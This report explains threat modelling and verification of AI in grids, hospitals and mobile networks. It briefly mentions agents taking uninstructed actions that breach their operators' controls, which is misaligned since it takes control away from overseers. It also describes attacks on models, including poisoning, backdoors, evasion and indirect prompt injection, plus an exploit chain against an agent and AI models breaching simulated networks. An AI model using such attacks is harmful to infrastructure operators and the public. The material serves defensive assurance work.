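# Threat modelling and verification of AI systems in critical infrastructure: energy, health and communications

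## How AI is used in power, health and communications systems, and what assurance means

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health, security or the economy. It includes power grids, hospitals and communications networks, all of which now use models trained on data. These models predict tomorrow's electricity demand in Texas, identify a suspected stroke on a scan, or correct faults in a mobile network. Threat modelling means documenting how such a system could cause harm, by attack or by accident, and what its owner does about each possibility. Verification means showing that the system meets its requirements. Both are older than AI, and engineers developed most of the methods for machinery and software whose behaviour was specified in advance.

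The usual definition of AI in this field is broad. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) issued with seven partner agencies in December 2025, defines AI as any system that turns inputs from machines and people into predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment. This includes rule-based control logic that factories have run for decades. The hard problems come from a narrower group: machine-learning models, which derive their rules from data; large language models (LLMs), which generate text in answer to a prompt; and agents, which pursue a task over several steps with limited human direction.

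Recent American documents call AI "super intelligence" or "SI". On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directed federal agencies to use these terms instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term covers the same technologies as the statutory definition of AI and implies no level of capability. As the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order changes no statute, puts no duty on private companies and leaves older regulations and contracts as they were, though the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is already changing its wording.

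### Four roles for an AI component

The established use of AI in power systems is forecasting, in which a model predicts a quantity and someone else makes the decision. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's grids, surveyed AI in grid operations in November 2024. Nine months later the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90 per cent of the state's electric load, reviewed its own uses in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). It was using two forecasting tools. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries hold, and the other predicts the demand of large flexible loads, which are big customers that can cut their consumption at short notice. Every hour, each tool forecasts the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week in hourly steps. The main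 forecast is the average of seven models, most of them built from decision trees, and a neural network supplies an additional forecast for some kinds of extreme weather. When the forecast is wrong, operators may hold too little generation in reserve or pay for reserve they don't need. They usually have some time to notice the error, and other instruments that can help them detect it.

An adviser recommends an action or directs a person's attention in a particular case. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised software from the company Viz.ai that examines CT scans of the brain for a blocked large vessel and, if it finds signs of one, alerts a stroke specialist while the first clinician is still reading the scan as usual. A false alert takes up a few minutes of the specialist's time, and a miss does no extra harm as long as the clinician reads the scan as carefully as before.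 Every adviser's weak point is its reliance on people staying this careful. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operators who lean on an AI system can miss whatever it misses, and can lose the skill to run the equipment by hand. In power, advice from language models was still a proposal when ERCOT wrote its review, which listed as a potential use an LLM that would read grid measurements and suggest emergency measures such as load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of some customers to save the rest of the grid.

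An automatic controller acts without waiting for human approval. The iLet insulin pump, which the FDA cleared in 2023, starts from little more than the wearer's body weight, calculates a dose every five minutes, and keeps adapting its dosing to that person. Some industrial controllers likewise run small pre-trained models to balance loads or hold equipment in a known safe state. A controller's mistake takes effect before anyone has reviewed it, and it can repeat at every cycle. The short list of possible actions limits the damage. The pump can give more insulin or less, and its designers can cap the dose.

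That list gets much longer with an agent. In 2025, Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud presented RAN Guardian, an agent built on Google's Gemini models and designed to monitor mobile radio networks, diagnose poor performance and carry out corrections. An agent chooses its own sequence of steps and can do anything its tools and permissions allow. Errors also compound across steps. If each of twenty steps has a 99 per cent chance of going right, independently of the others, and the agent never catches its own mistakes, the whole task succeeds only about 82 per cent of the time.

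The consequences of an error grow roughly in the order forecaster, adviser, controller, agent, as people review less and the system can take more kinds of action. The order is rough because a system's role depends on what its output feeds. ERCOT runs a program that decides every few minutes how much each power station should produce. When ERCOT investigated odd prices in its real-time market, it traced most of them to erroneous data going into that program. Some such errors could go undetected for more than six months. A forecast that feeds directly into such a program is part of a controller, and its designers should analyse it as one.

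### Office networks, plant networks and the layers between them

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, such as protection relays in a substation or the control system of a hospital's oxygen supply. Information technology (IT) covers office systems such as email, billing and records. An IT department that suspects an intrusion can often disconnect a server to repair it. Disconnecting an OT controller may stop the process it controls, so a security measure in OT can create a safety problem. The two terms therefore need separate definitions. CISA and ASD's ACSC always use "safety" to mean physical safety, and "security" to mean protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems.

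Engineers usually draw an industrial network using the layers of the Purdue model, which researchers at Purdue University devised for factories in the early 1990s. The joint guidance places AI in these layers as follows.

| Purdue level | What sits there | Typical AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors and other actuators | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local control | Programmable logic controllers and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
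| 2: local supervision | Operators' screens and the supervisory systems behind them (SCADA) | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, which store the plant's measurements | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and company-wide systems | LLMs and agents for workflow; analysis of OT and IT data together |

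Predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. An error at level 1 moves a machine, whereas an error at level 5 at first affects only a document. Much of an industrial site's security depends on controlling what passes between levels, and an AI system that needs plant data, office data and a link to its vendor spans several of them.

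The model fits a power station well, but it fits hospitals and communications networks only loosely. A hospital's infusion pumps are like level 1 systems and its patient records are like level 4, but the two often share a network, and clinicians need them to. In a communications network, the physical process and the information system are nearly the same thing.

### Threat, hazard, verification, validation, assurance

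A threat is a person, group or event that could exploit a weakness and cause harm. A hazard is a state of the system that, together with unfavourable conditions, leads to a loss such as death, injury or a blackout. For example, a power line that is live while a crew works on it is a hazard, and an intruder who falsifies the line's status on the operator's screen is a threat. A mislabelled switch can produce the same hazard without an intruder. Security engineers have tended to list threats and safety engineers to list hazards, which is one reason their analyses of the same plant can look so different.

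Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation means showing that those requirements are right for its real use. In a fictional case from CISA and ASD's ACSC, a company wants a model to detect coming failures in an industrial generator 30 days ahead, with few false alarms and without using more than 80 per cent of the network's bandwidth. Engineers can verify each requirement against past records and measured traffic. But if the replacement part takes three months to arrive, a model that passes every test would still leave the company without a generator. Only validation would catch this problem, and it requires people who know how the company buys parts.

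Assurance is confidence that a system is acceptably safe or secure, together with the argument and evidence that justify it. It applies only to a stated use. A model that is well assured as an adviser to a trained operator may have no assurance as a controller, because the evidence for the advisory use depended on the operator catching the model's mistakes.

For many industrial systems, the required level of confidence comes from IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electrical and programmable equipment. It grades a safety function, such as "close the fuel valve when pressure passes the limit", by how rarely it may fail dangerously. The function includes everything from the sensor to the valve. The four safety integrity levels (SILs) are defined on two scales. The per-demand scale applies to functions needed no more than once a year, and the hourly scale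 to those needed more often or continuously. Each level's range includes its lower bound but not its upper one.

| Level | Average probability of dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

At SIL 2, an emergency shutdown must fail less than once in every hundred times it is needed. At SIL 3 on the hourly scale, dangerous failures must occur less than once per ten million hours, or about 1,140 years. Medical device software follows a separate standard, IEC 62304, which has three classes based on how badly a failure could injure someone.

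### Why learned components fit the old methods badly

Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from records of many valves. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults are mistakes that were there from the start, so IEC 61508 has no failure rate for code. Instead, it prescribes methods for developing and checking software that become stricter at each higher safety integrity level (SIL), on the assumption that a disciplined process leaves few mistakes. In the 2010 edition, the table of software design techniques marks AI for fault correction as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upward.

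That discipline starts from a complete specification, which a learned component hardly ever has. Developers train a model to recognise strokes because nobody can specify what a stroke looks like in terms of pixels. Thousands of labelled scans take the place of the specification, and for cases they do not cover, such as a rare anatomy or a new scanner, there is no agreed statement of what the software should do.

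In a conventional protection relay, a reviewer can find the instruction that opens the breaker when current exceeds the limit, and can check that every instruction serves a requirement and has been run in a test. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, often millions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement. Test coverage also loses most of its meaning, because a single input can run nearly every line of the program while revealing very little about what the next input will do. The difficulty varies with the type of model. A person can read a small decision tree as a chain of if-then questions, but averaging hundreds of trees, as some of ERCOT's forecasting models do, makes a model more accurate and much harder to read.

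Behaviour also depends on data. Two teams can run identical training code on different records and get components that behave differently, so data needs the controls that engineers once applied only to source code. ERCOT found much of its own data incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access, and expects to retune its models continuously because the grid keeps changing. An unchanged component can perform worse if conditions move away from those in its training data, a change engineers call distribution shift. Language models may also answer the same question differently the second time, because their developers usually build in some randomness.

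Finally, the vendor may replace a model that an operator uses over the internet with a new version under the same name. The operator's test results would then be for a version it no longer uses. A contract can require the vendor to give notice of changes or keep the version fixed, but the operator still depends on the vendor's records of what changed.

Most of the code around a model is conventional, including the part that checks the model's inputs and limits its outputs. Established software engineering methods still apply in full to that conventional code.

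### What is peculiar to infrastructure

Grids, intensive care units and emergency call networks run day and night, so operators can't take them out of service for a month of trials. They can test on live equipment only in short windows, such as a planned outage at a power station or a few hours at night on a mobile network. These windows fall at quiet times, so the tests show little about how a component behaves under the year's worst conditions.

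The equipment is also old. Industrial controllers commonly stay in service for decades, and many date from a time when designers assumed that anyone on the network was authorised to be there. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, the US National Security Agency now advises owners of OT in defence and national security settings to assume that an adversary may already be inside, and to verify every user, device and communication continuously. Retrofitting these checks to legacy equipment is slow. The agency also warns that adding AI to OT opens new routes for attack. Security rules can restrict the use of AI too. ERCOT notes that NERC's standards limit its use of cloud computing, where most other industries do their heavy machine-learning work.

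The most important design constraint is that these systems often have no safe "off" state. A factory robot can stop when it detects a fault, but stopping a power grid, a ventilator or an emergency telephone line causes the very harm that engineers are trying to prevent. An engineer can still switch off the AI component alone if an older controller, or a person who remembers how to do the job, can take over at once. That fallback needs its own maintenance, testing and practice, and a company that bought the AI to save on staff may be reluctant to pay for them.

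### Six places to start

Engineers have responded with six approaches, which differ mainly in where they start. Security threat modelling starts with who might want to interfere and which data feed, model file or supplier they could reach. Hazard analysis starts with unacceptable losses and works back to the states and control actions that could cause them. A third group of methods starts with what safeguards share, because a poisoned data set or a failed cloud service can defeat several of them together. These methods put attacks and accidents into one model.

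Engineers use formal verification to try to prove mathematically that an AI component satisfies a precise property, such as "never raises the voltage above this limit", for every input in a stated set. With runtime assurance, they assume that the component will sometimes be wrong, so each action is checked during operation, and a simpler, trusted controller takes over when an action would be unsafe. An assurance case starts with the claim that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use and works down to the evidence that would support it. Someone will eventually have to defend that claim before a regulator, a hospital board or an inquiry.

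## Starting from the attacker: security threat modelling

Testing estimates how often a component fails on inputs like those in the test. If a model fails on one input in a million, a team that tries 100,000 random inputs has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure, and its confidence is more or less justified if everyday use resembles the test. But an attacker can deliberately search for a failing input for months, and then use it at every site that runs the same model. Security engineers therefore give little weight to how rarely a failure occurs in ordinary use. They ask who might want to cause it, what those people can reach, and how much effort it would take.

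Threat modelling is their routine for answering these questions. The *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, a short statement by practitioners, reduces it to four steps: establishing what the team is building, what could go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the result is good enough.

### From a diagram to a ranked list

A hypothetical but ordinary example is an AI assistant in a transmission control room, where operators switch high-voltage lines in and out of service. An operator types a question, such as how to isolate a particular transformer for maintenance. A search program finds relevant passages in equipment manuals, maintenance tickets and notices from equipment vendors, and a large language model uses them to write an answer. The assistant is not connected to the switches, so the operator reads the answer, decides what to do, and gives the command on a separate system.

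The team first draws a diagram of the data flows. It shows the outside parties (vendors, contractors, the model's supplier and the operator), the programs that process data, the stores of manuals, tickets, notices and logs, and an arrow for every movement of data between them. The team will miss threats to any data flow left off the diagram, so it checks the diagram against the real network settings as well as the design documents.

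The team then marks the trust boundaries. These are the places where data or commands pass between people or machines that the owner trusts to different degrees. This assistant has five:

- Vendors' notices enter the company from outside.
- Contractors write in the ticket system that the assistant searches.
- The model's files and updates come from a supplier.
- Inside the model's input, passages from documents sit next to the operator's question and the designers' instructions.
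- The operator carries information from the assistant, on the office network, to the switching system on the control network.

The last one is easy to overlook because no cable crosses it.

At each boundary the team works through STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat, each of which violates one security property. According to an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created STRIDE in 1999, and Microsoft popularised it through a book in 2004.

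| Category | Property at stake | Example in the control room |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | Someone sends a notice in a vendor's name |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes a step in a stored manual |
| Repudiation | Accountability | After a switching error, nobody can prove what the assistant displayed |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A contractor gets the assistant to reveal restricted network diagrams |
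| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of requests makes the assistant useless during a storm |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A person who may only read tickets finds a way to close them |

This produces a long list that mixes minor and serious threats. To see how individual threats combine into an attack, the team draws an attack tree, a technique that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised in the late 1990s. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the routes to it branch out below. At some branches the attacker needs only one of the options, and at others must complete every step. If the team estimates the cost of each step to the attacker, it adds the costs where every step is needed and takes the lowest where one option is enough.

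Here the goal is that an operator acts on a false switching step. The costs, in days of skilled work, are invented for illustration.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Manuals | Editing rights on the company network (20) and a change that the document's owner overlooks (5) | 25 |
| Vendor notices | A way to get a false notice accepted (2) and wording that operators believe (3) | 5 |
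| Model file | Control of the supplier's file (60) and a way past the company's checks (10) | 70 |

The easiest route takes the attacker five days, so the team starts there. If the company accepts only notices with a valid digital signature, the attacker has to steal a vendor's signing key, and that route might then take 45 days. The manuals would become the easiest route, at 25 days, and further spending on the notices would gain almost nothing.

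Ranking threats also requires judging the consequence of each one. Leaking a manual that anyone can download matters little, however easy it is, whereas a false statement that a power line is dead could kill someone. For each threat near the top, the team can remove the feature that creates it, add a control, make a supplier responsible by contract, or accept the risk in writing. The team then goes through the diagram again, because every control adds weaknesses of its own. It repeats the exercise whenever the system changes.

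### What a learned component adds

All of this applies to the assistant's servers and accounts, as it would to any software. The model brings further threats because its behaviour depends on data that other people can influence. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST report, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attacks on models by the stage of the model's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. The attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong results (a violation of integrity) or extract secrets (which the taxonomy files under privacy). With generative models, the attacker may also want to get around the developer's restrictions, which the taxonomy calls misuse. An attacker with full knowledge of the system makes a "white-box" attack, one who can only send queries makes a "black-box" attack, and "gray-box" attacks fall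 in between. Engineers study white-box attacks even where they are unlikely, to test a defence against the worst case.

Six kinds of attack matter most for infrastructure.

| Attack | Stage | Goal | Access | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning: corrupting what the model learns | Training | Integrity or availability | Part of the training data, or the model's parameters | Varies; more knowledge allows a more precise effect |
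| Evasion: altering an input so that the model misjudges it | Deployment | Integrity | The input, or the ability to send queries | From almost none to full |
| Model theft: reconstructing the model from its answers | Deployment | Privacy | The ability to send queries | Little |
| Data extraction: recovering training data or other private data | Deployment | Privacy | The ability to send queries | Little |
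| Indirect prompt injection: placing instructions in material that the model will read | Deployment | Integrity, availability or privacy | A document, message or web page that the system retrieves | Little |
| Supply-chain compromise: tampering with a model, library or data set before the operator receives it | Before deployment | Any of these | A supplier's files or code | Often full, for that component |

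An attacker could poison a demand forecaster by slipping false meter readings into the records the utility uses to retrain it. A backdoor is a more selective form of poisoning, in which the model behaves normally until an input contains a pattern the attacker chose. Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later input. Backdoors are also hard to find by testing, since the testers don't know the pattern.

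Evasion needs no access to the training data. An intruder who can shift a few sensor readings might stop an anomaly detector from raising an alarm while a pump overheats. Model theft can make evasion easier, because an attacker can practise on a copy as often as necessary without anyone noticing. Data extraction is a particular worry in health, where a model trained on patient records may reveal some of them.

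Indirect prompt injection is the threat that most affects the control-room assistant. A language model receives its designers' instructions, the operator's question and the retrieved passages as one stretch of text, and no mechanism reliably stops it from treating a sentence in a ticket as an instruction. Nothing therefore enforces the fourth boundary on the team's diagram. The article in Infosecurity Magazine compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a website. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by fixing in advance which part of a query is command and which is data, but prompt injection exploits the flexibility for which people buy language models. According to the article, a complete cure is therefore unlikely, and the best that can be expected is statistical evidence that such attacks seldom succeed.

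The problem also affects machine-learning systems other than language models. Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues report no comparable proofs for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Developers adopt most defences because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

Attackers can also combine these attacks with ordinary software flaws. In July 2025, testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two such flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers at first thought that other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the whole chain worked about half the time. It could have given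 an attacker remote control of the systems the agent could reach in that session. A team that ranked the two flaws separately would have put both near the bottom of its list, which is a good reason to draw an attack tree.

Many teams use ATLAS, a public catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE, to work out the steps of such a chain. Like MITRE's older ATT&CK catalogue for conventional networks, it arranges attacks by tactic (what the attacker wants at that step, such as initial access) and technique (how the attacker gets it), but it covers attacks on AI systems. NIST's taxonomy is better for defining an attack, while ATLAS makes it easier to notice a step the team left out.

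Both need frequent revision. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft new edition of its taxonomy, SP 2400-102, with comments open until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks against agents and adds a separate index of them. For an agent, the access column of the table above grows quickly, because every tool it can use and every page it reads is a possible route for an attacker.

### The assistant's threats, consequences and controls

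With the AI-specific attacks included, the team can complete the threat model for the control room.

| Threat | Consequence | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| A false notice arrives in a vendor's name | An operator applies a wrong setting to protection equipment | Accept only signed notices; confirm urgent ones by phone, using a number already on file |
| Text in a ticket acts as an instruction to the model | The answer omits a warning or changes a step | Show the source passage beside the answer; take switching steps word for word from approved procedures; give the assistant no means to send or change anything |
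| An insider or intruder alters a manual | Every operator who asks gets the same wrong step | Require two people to approve changes; keep a version history |
| The model's file contains hidden code or a backdoor | An intruder gains a foothold in the company's network, or the model misbehaves on cue | Allow only file formats that cannot run code; compare each file with the publisher's fingerprint; run the model on a server without internet access |
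| A user coaxes restricted documents out of the assistant | Outsiders learn where the grid is weakest | Apply each user's own permissions at the search step; limit and record queries |
| Someone overloads the assistant | Operators lose it when they are busiest | Keep the manuals searchable without it; practise working without it |
| Somebody deletes or edits the records | Investigators can't tell whether the document, the model or the operator was wrong | Store the question, passages, answer and model version where the assistant's account cannot change them |
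| An upgrade lets the assistant write tickets, and an attacker exploits this | A false entry shows a live line as safe to work on | Repeat the threat model before granting any permission; use a separate account with narrow rights |

Evasion and model theft are omitted because they rank low for this system. The assistant doesn't classify sensor readings, and the model is a commercial product, so a copy would reveal little about the grid.

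The strongest controls in the table work even if the model does what an attacker wants. For example, blocking an assistant from writing tickets prevents it from writing a false one. By contrast, showing operators the source passages works only while they keep reading them.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that the usual monitoring of networks, devices and user accounts may miss prompt injection entirely, and that disconnecting one machine may not contain a compromised agent with access to several services. The control room's log must therefore include the retrieved passages, where an injected instruction would be visible, and someone on every shift must be able to cancel the assistant's credentials.

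### What a scan of model files can catch

The table's fourth threat, a tampered model file, is the easiest for engineers to check by machine. The usual safeguard is an AI bill of materials, an inventory of the data, models, libraries and services used to build an AI system. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory started with such an inventory and ended up with something different.

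In a first pilot, the team designed an inventory with ten categories, from training data to limits on use. Many entries depended on publishers' statements that nobody could verify, and filling them in by hand took too long for many models. In a second pilot, the team applied the inventory to the laboratory's own language-model platform and to Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions required information that the publisher had never released. The team also concluded that a list of components doesn't show how they combine to create a weakness.

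The third pilot, AI Risk Scanning (AIRS), began with threats instead. The team selected 22 threats that could show up in a model's files or behaviour, grouped them under ATLAS categories, and linked them to 41 fields of evidence, many of which software can fill in. Some model file formats can carry code that runs as soon as someone loads the file, so AIRS permits only formats that can't. It also calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and compares it with the recorded one. The team tested these checks on a compressed version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, planting one file in an unsafe format and another with a single altered byte, and the scan blocked both.

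An inventory would list the same name, version and licence for the altered file as for the original. Including the hash protects against this only if somebody recalculates it before loading the file. But the two planted faults were of the easiest kind to detect, and a matching hash proves only that the file is the one the publisher released. If the publisher's training data introduced a backdoor, the file would still pass the hash check.

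AIRS was much less effective at detecting what a model had learned. One probe used the probability that a model assigns to particular texts to look for signs that they had contaminated its training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, it scored 0.65 on contaminated material and 0.51 in a control run. When the team set the probe to raise false alarms on 5 per cent of clean texts, it flagged half of the contaminated ones, but also 27 per cent in the control run. The trial used only 30 items, and Nathanson and colleagues recommend using such probes to decide what to examine further, not to accept a model.

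AIRS doesn't cover document retrieval, tools or agents, so in the control room it would address only one of the table's eight rows. The inventory is still worth keeping because, when a supplier announces a flaw, the operator needs to know within the hour which sites run the affected component, and a scan of one file won't show that.

### How much skill an attack now takes

The costs in an attack tree are based on guesses about how many people have the skill, how fast they work and when they give up. AI has made these guesses less reliable. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) uses the term "attack compression" for how agents reduce the time, skill and money needed for each phase of an attack.

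The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks AI cyber capability by timing how long human experts need for cyber tasks and finding the longest tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two models released after that, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well ahead of both trends. The measure is now close to its limit, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

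AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. The range most relevant to a utility is Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026 Mythos Preview failed to complete it. AISI cautioned against finding this reassuring, because the model got stuck in the office-network part of the range, before its skill with industrial equipment was tested. A newer version of the model then completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, in six of ten.

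Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. The networks had no defenders, and the model began with access to them. Cooling Tower therefore shows that an AI system can get through a simulated office network to industrial controls and complete an attack there, if nobody is defending it. It is poor evidence about a real power station, which has its own safety relays and staff who notice when a pump stops.

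The most recent result comes from Zero Energy, a harder range that simulates a research company's office network and contains no industrial equipment. The network has hardened security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* recounts that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two such models had solved it.

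| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs, as well as the reasons for caution. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was monitoring the network, one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. However, AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results.

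Several assumptions common in older threat models no longer hold. One is that only a state or a rare expert could break into a well-secured office network. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects models with similar skills to be available for anyone to download during 2027, since downloadable models have been four to six months behind the best ones. Another is that a network is reasonably safe if its owner knows of no route through it. Zero Energy's designers had planted no route, but the models found their own. Attackers also have less reason to give up, because $10,000 would pay for about 60 median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra.

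In the attack tree for the control room, the route through the manuals takes 25 days, 20 of which are spent getting editing rights on the company network. If an AI system cuts those 20 days to one, the route takes six days, barely longer than the false vendor notice that the team hurried to fix. The routes through the signing key and the supplier's file may become faster too, though nobody has measured by how much. The NCSC advises organisations to review any risk analysis that dates from 2025 or earlier.

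Some assumptions still hold. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that the result doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team, so monitoring is still worthwhile. The test also didn't involve getting physical access to a site. But attackers are already using AI outside simulations. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

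The NCSC wants organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, but a utility that can update a substation controller only during a planned outage can't do that. It can follow the NCSC's advice to take internet-facing equipment offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor it, because a controller can go on working without an internet connection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh also urged organisations to make sure they can isolate compromised systems while maintaining critical services. For a grid operator, that means deciding in advance which connections to cut and practising working without them.

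### Harm without an attacker

Suppose a crew replaces a relay and nobody withdraws the old manual. The assistant quotes the manual correctly, and an operator follows a procedure for equipment that is no longer there. No one has spoofed or tampered with anything, and a team could work through all six STRIDE categories without noticing the problem.

Critics of threat modelling expect these systems to do harm mostly through such cases, and the security literature acknowledges that it leaves them out. Vassilev and colleagues exclude design flaws that cause failures such as inaccuracy without an attack. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the NIST workshop's report recognises that a technically secure system can still cause harm through wrong outputs or unsafe decisions. American agencies have begun to separate the two problems formally. In October 2026 NIST,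 the National Security Agency and CISA defined an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed under this definition, because an attacker directed it. The case of the outdated manual fits neither category, because there was no attacker and the assistant did what its operator asked.

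Security engineers reply that attacks and accidents often reach the operator by the same path, so one control can stop both. If the assistant shows the source passage with its date and the equipment's model number, the operator may notice an outdated manual as well as a forged one. Security engineers also argue that accident records understate the worst case, because two rare failures seldom coincide by chance but an attacker can cause both at once, for example on the coldest evening of the year.

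This is a good reason to do threat modelling even where accidents are the main worry, but the overlap is partial. A rule that two people must approve every change to a manual will stop a malicious edit, but it won't help with the old relay's manual, which nobody updated. To find that gap, analysts have to start from the harm, such as an injured worker or a blackout, and work back to its causes, as in hazard analysis.

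## Starting from the loss: hazard analysis

In the case of the outdated relay manual, a worker may get hurt even though nothing breaks. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that software has made such accidents common, and that analysts will keep missing them if they look for broken parts instead of starting from the losses.

In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe how NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to cut the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs registered a landing. The sensors normally also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. In a less costly example from Washington State, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that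 disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device worked as designed, but cars travel on ferries with their engines off, so the rental cars wouldn't start on arrival. The ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks came.

### What a list of failures leaves out

The older approach starts from the parts. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which *From Silos to Systems* (2024) traces to the 1940s, a team lists each component, the ways it can fail, and the effect of each failure on the whole system. Many teams also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores into a risk priority number. For an infusion pump, a flat battery might score 8, 3 and 2, which gives 48 out of 1,000. The team then works down the list from the highest number.

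Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) suits pumps, valves and relays, which fail in a few familiar ways and at recorded rates. Leveson and Thomas object that it assumes components behave the same alone as they do in the system and don't affect one another through feedback.

With a learned component, even listing the failures is difficult. Suppose a model gives a low risk score to a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, even though it has run exactly as its developers built it. The team should still list "misses a case" as a failure, but that entry covers causes as different as an unfamiliar blood analyser and a rare infection, and no maintenance record gives its frequency. The effect is just as hard to specify, because a missed case does no harm if a physician is already treating the patient but may be fatal if the nurse was relying on the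 software. FMEA can easily overlook this difference because it examines the model, the nurse and the physician one at a time.

### STPA, worked through for a sepsis alert

Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. The team defines the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, looks for unsafe control actions, and works out the scenarios that could lead to them. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to controllers that learn by trial and error, divides the same work into five steps by counting the writing of safety requirements as a separate step.

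A hypothetical hospital uses software that reads each patient's record every 15 minutes, calculates the patient's risk of sepsis, and alerts the nurse when the score passes a threshold. The nurse examines the patient and, if worried, calls a physician, who may order tests and antibiotics. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment with a 4 per cent increase in mortality.

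**Losses and hazards.** The team asks patients, clinicians and managers what they are not prepared to lose, and settles on three losses:

- L1: A patient dies of sepsis or suffers lasting harm from it.
- L2: A patient suffers harm from treatment that he or she didn't need.
- L3: Another patient comes to harm because staff were busy elsewhere.

The team also writes down three hazards, each marked with the losses it could cause:

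- H1: A patient with sepsis goes without treatment for longer than an agreed time [L1].
- H2: A patient without sepsis receives treatment for it [L2].
- H3: Nurses have no time for a patient who needs them [L1, L3].

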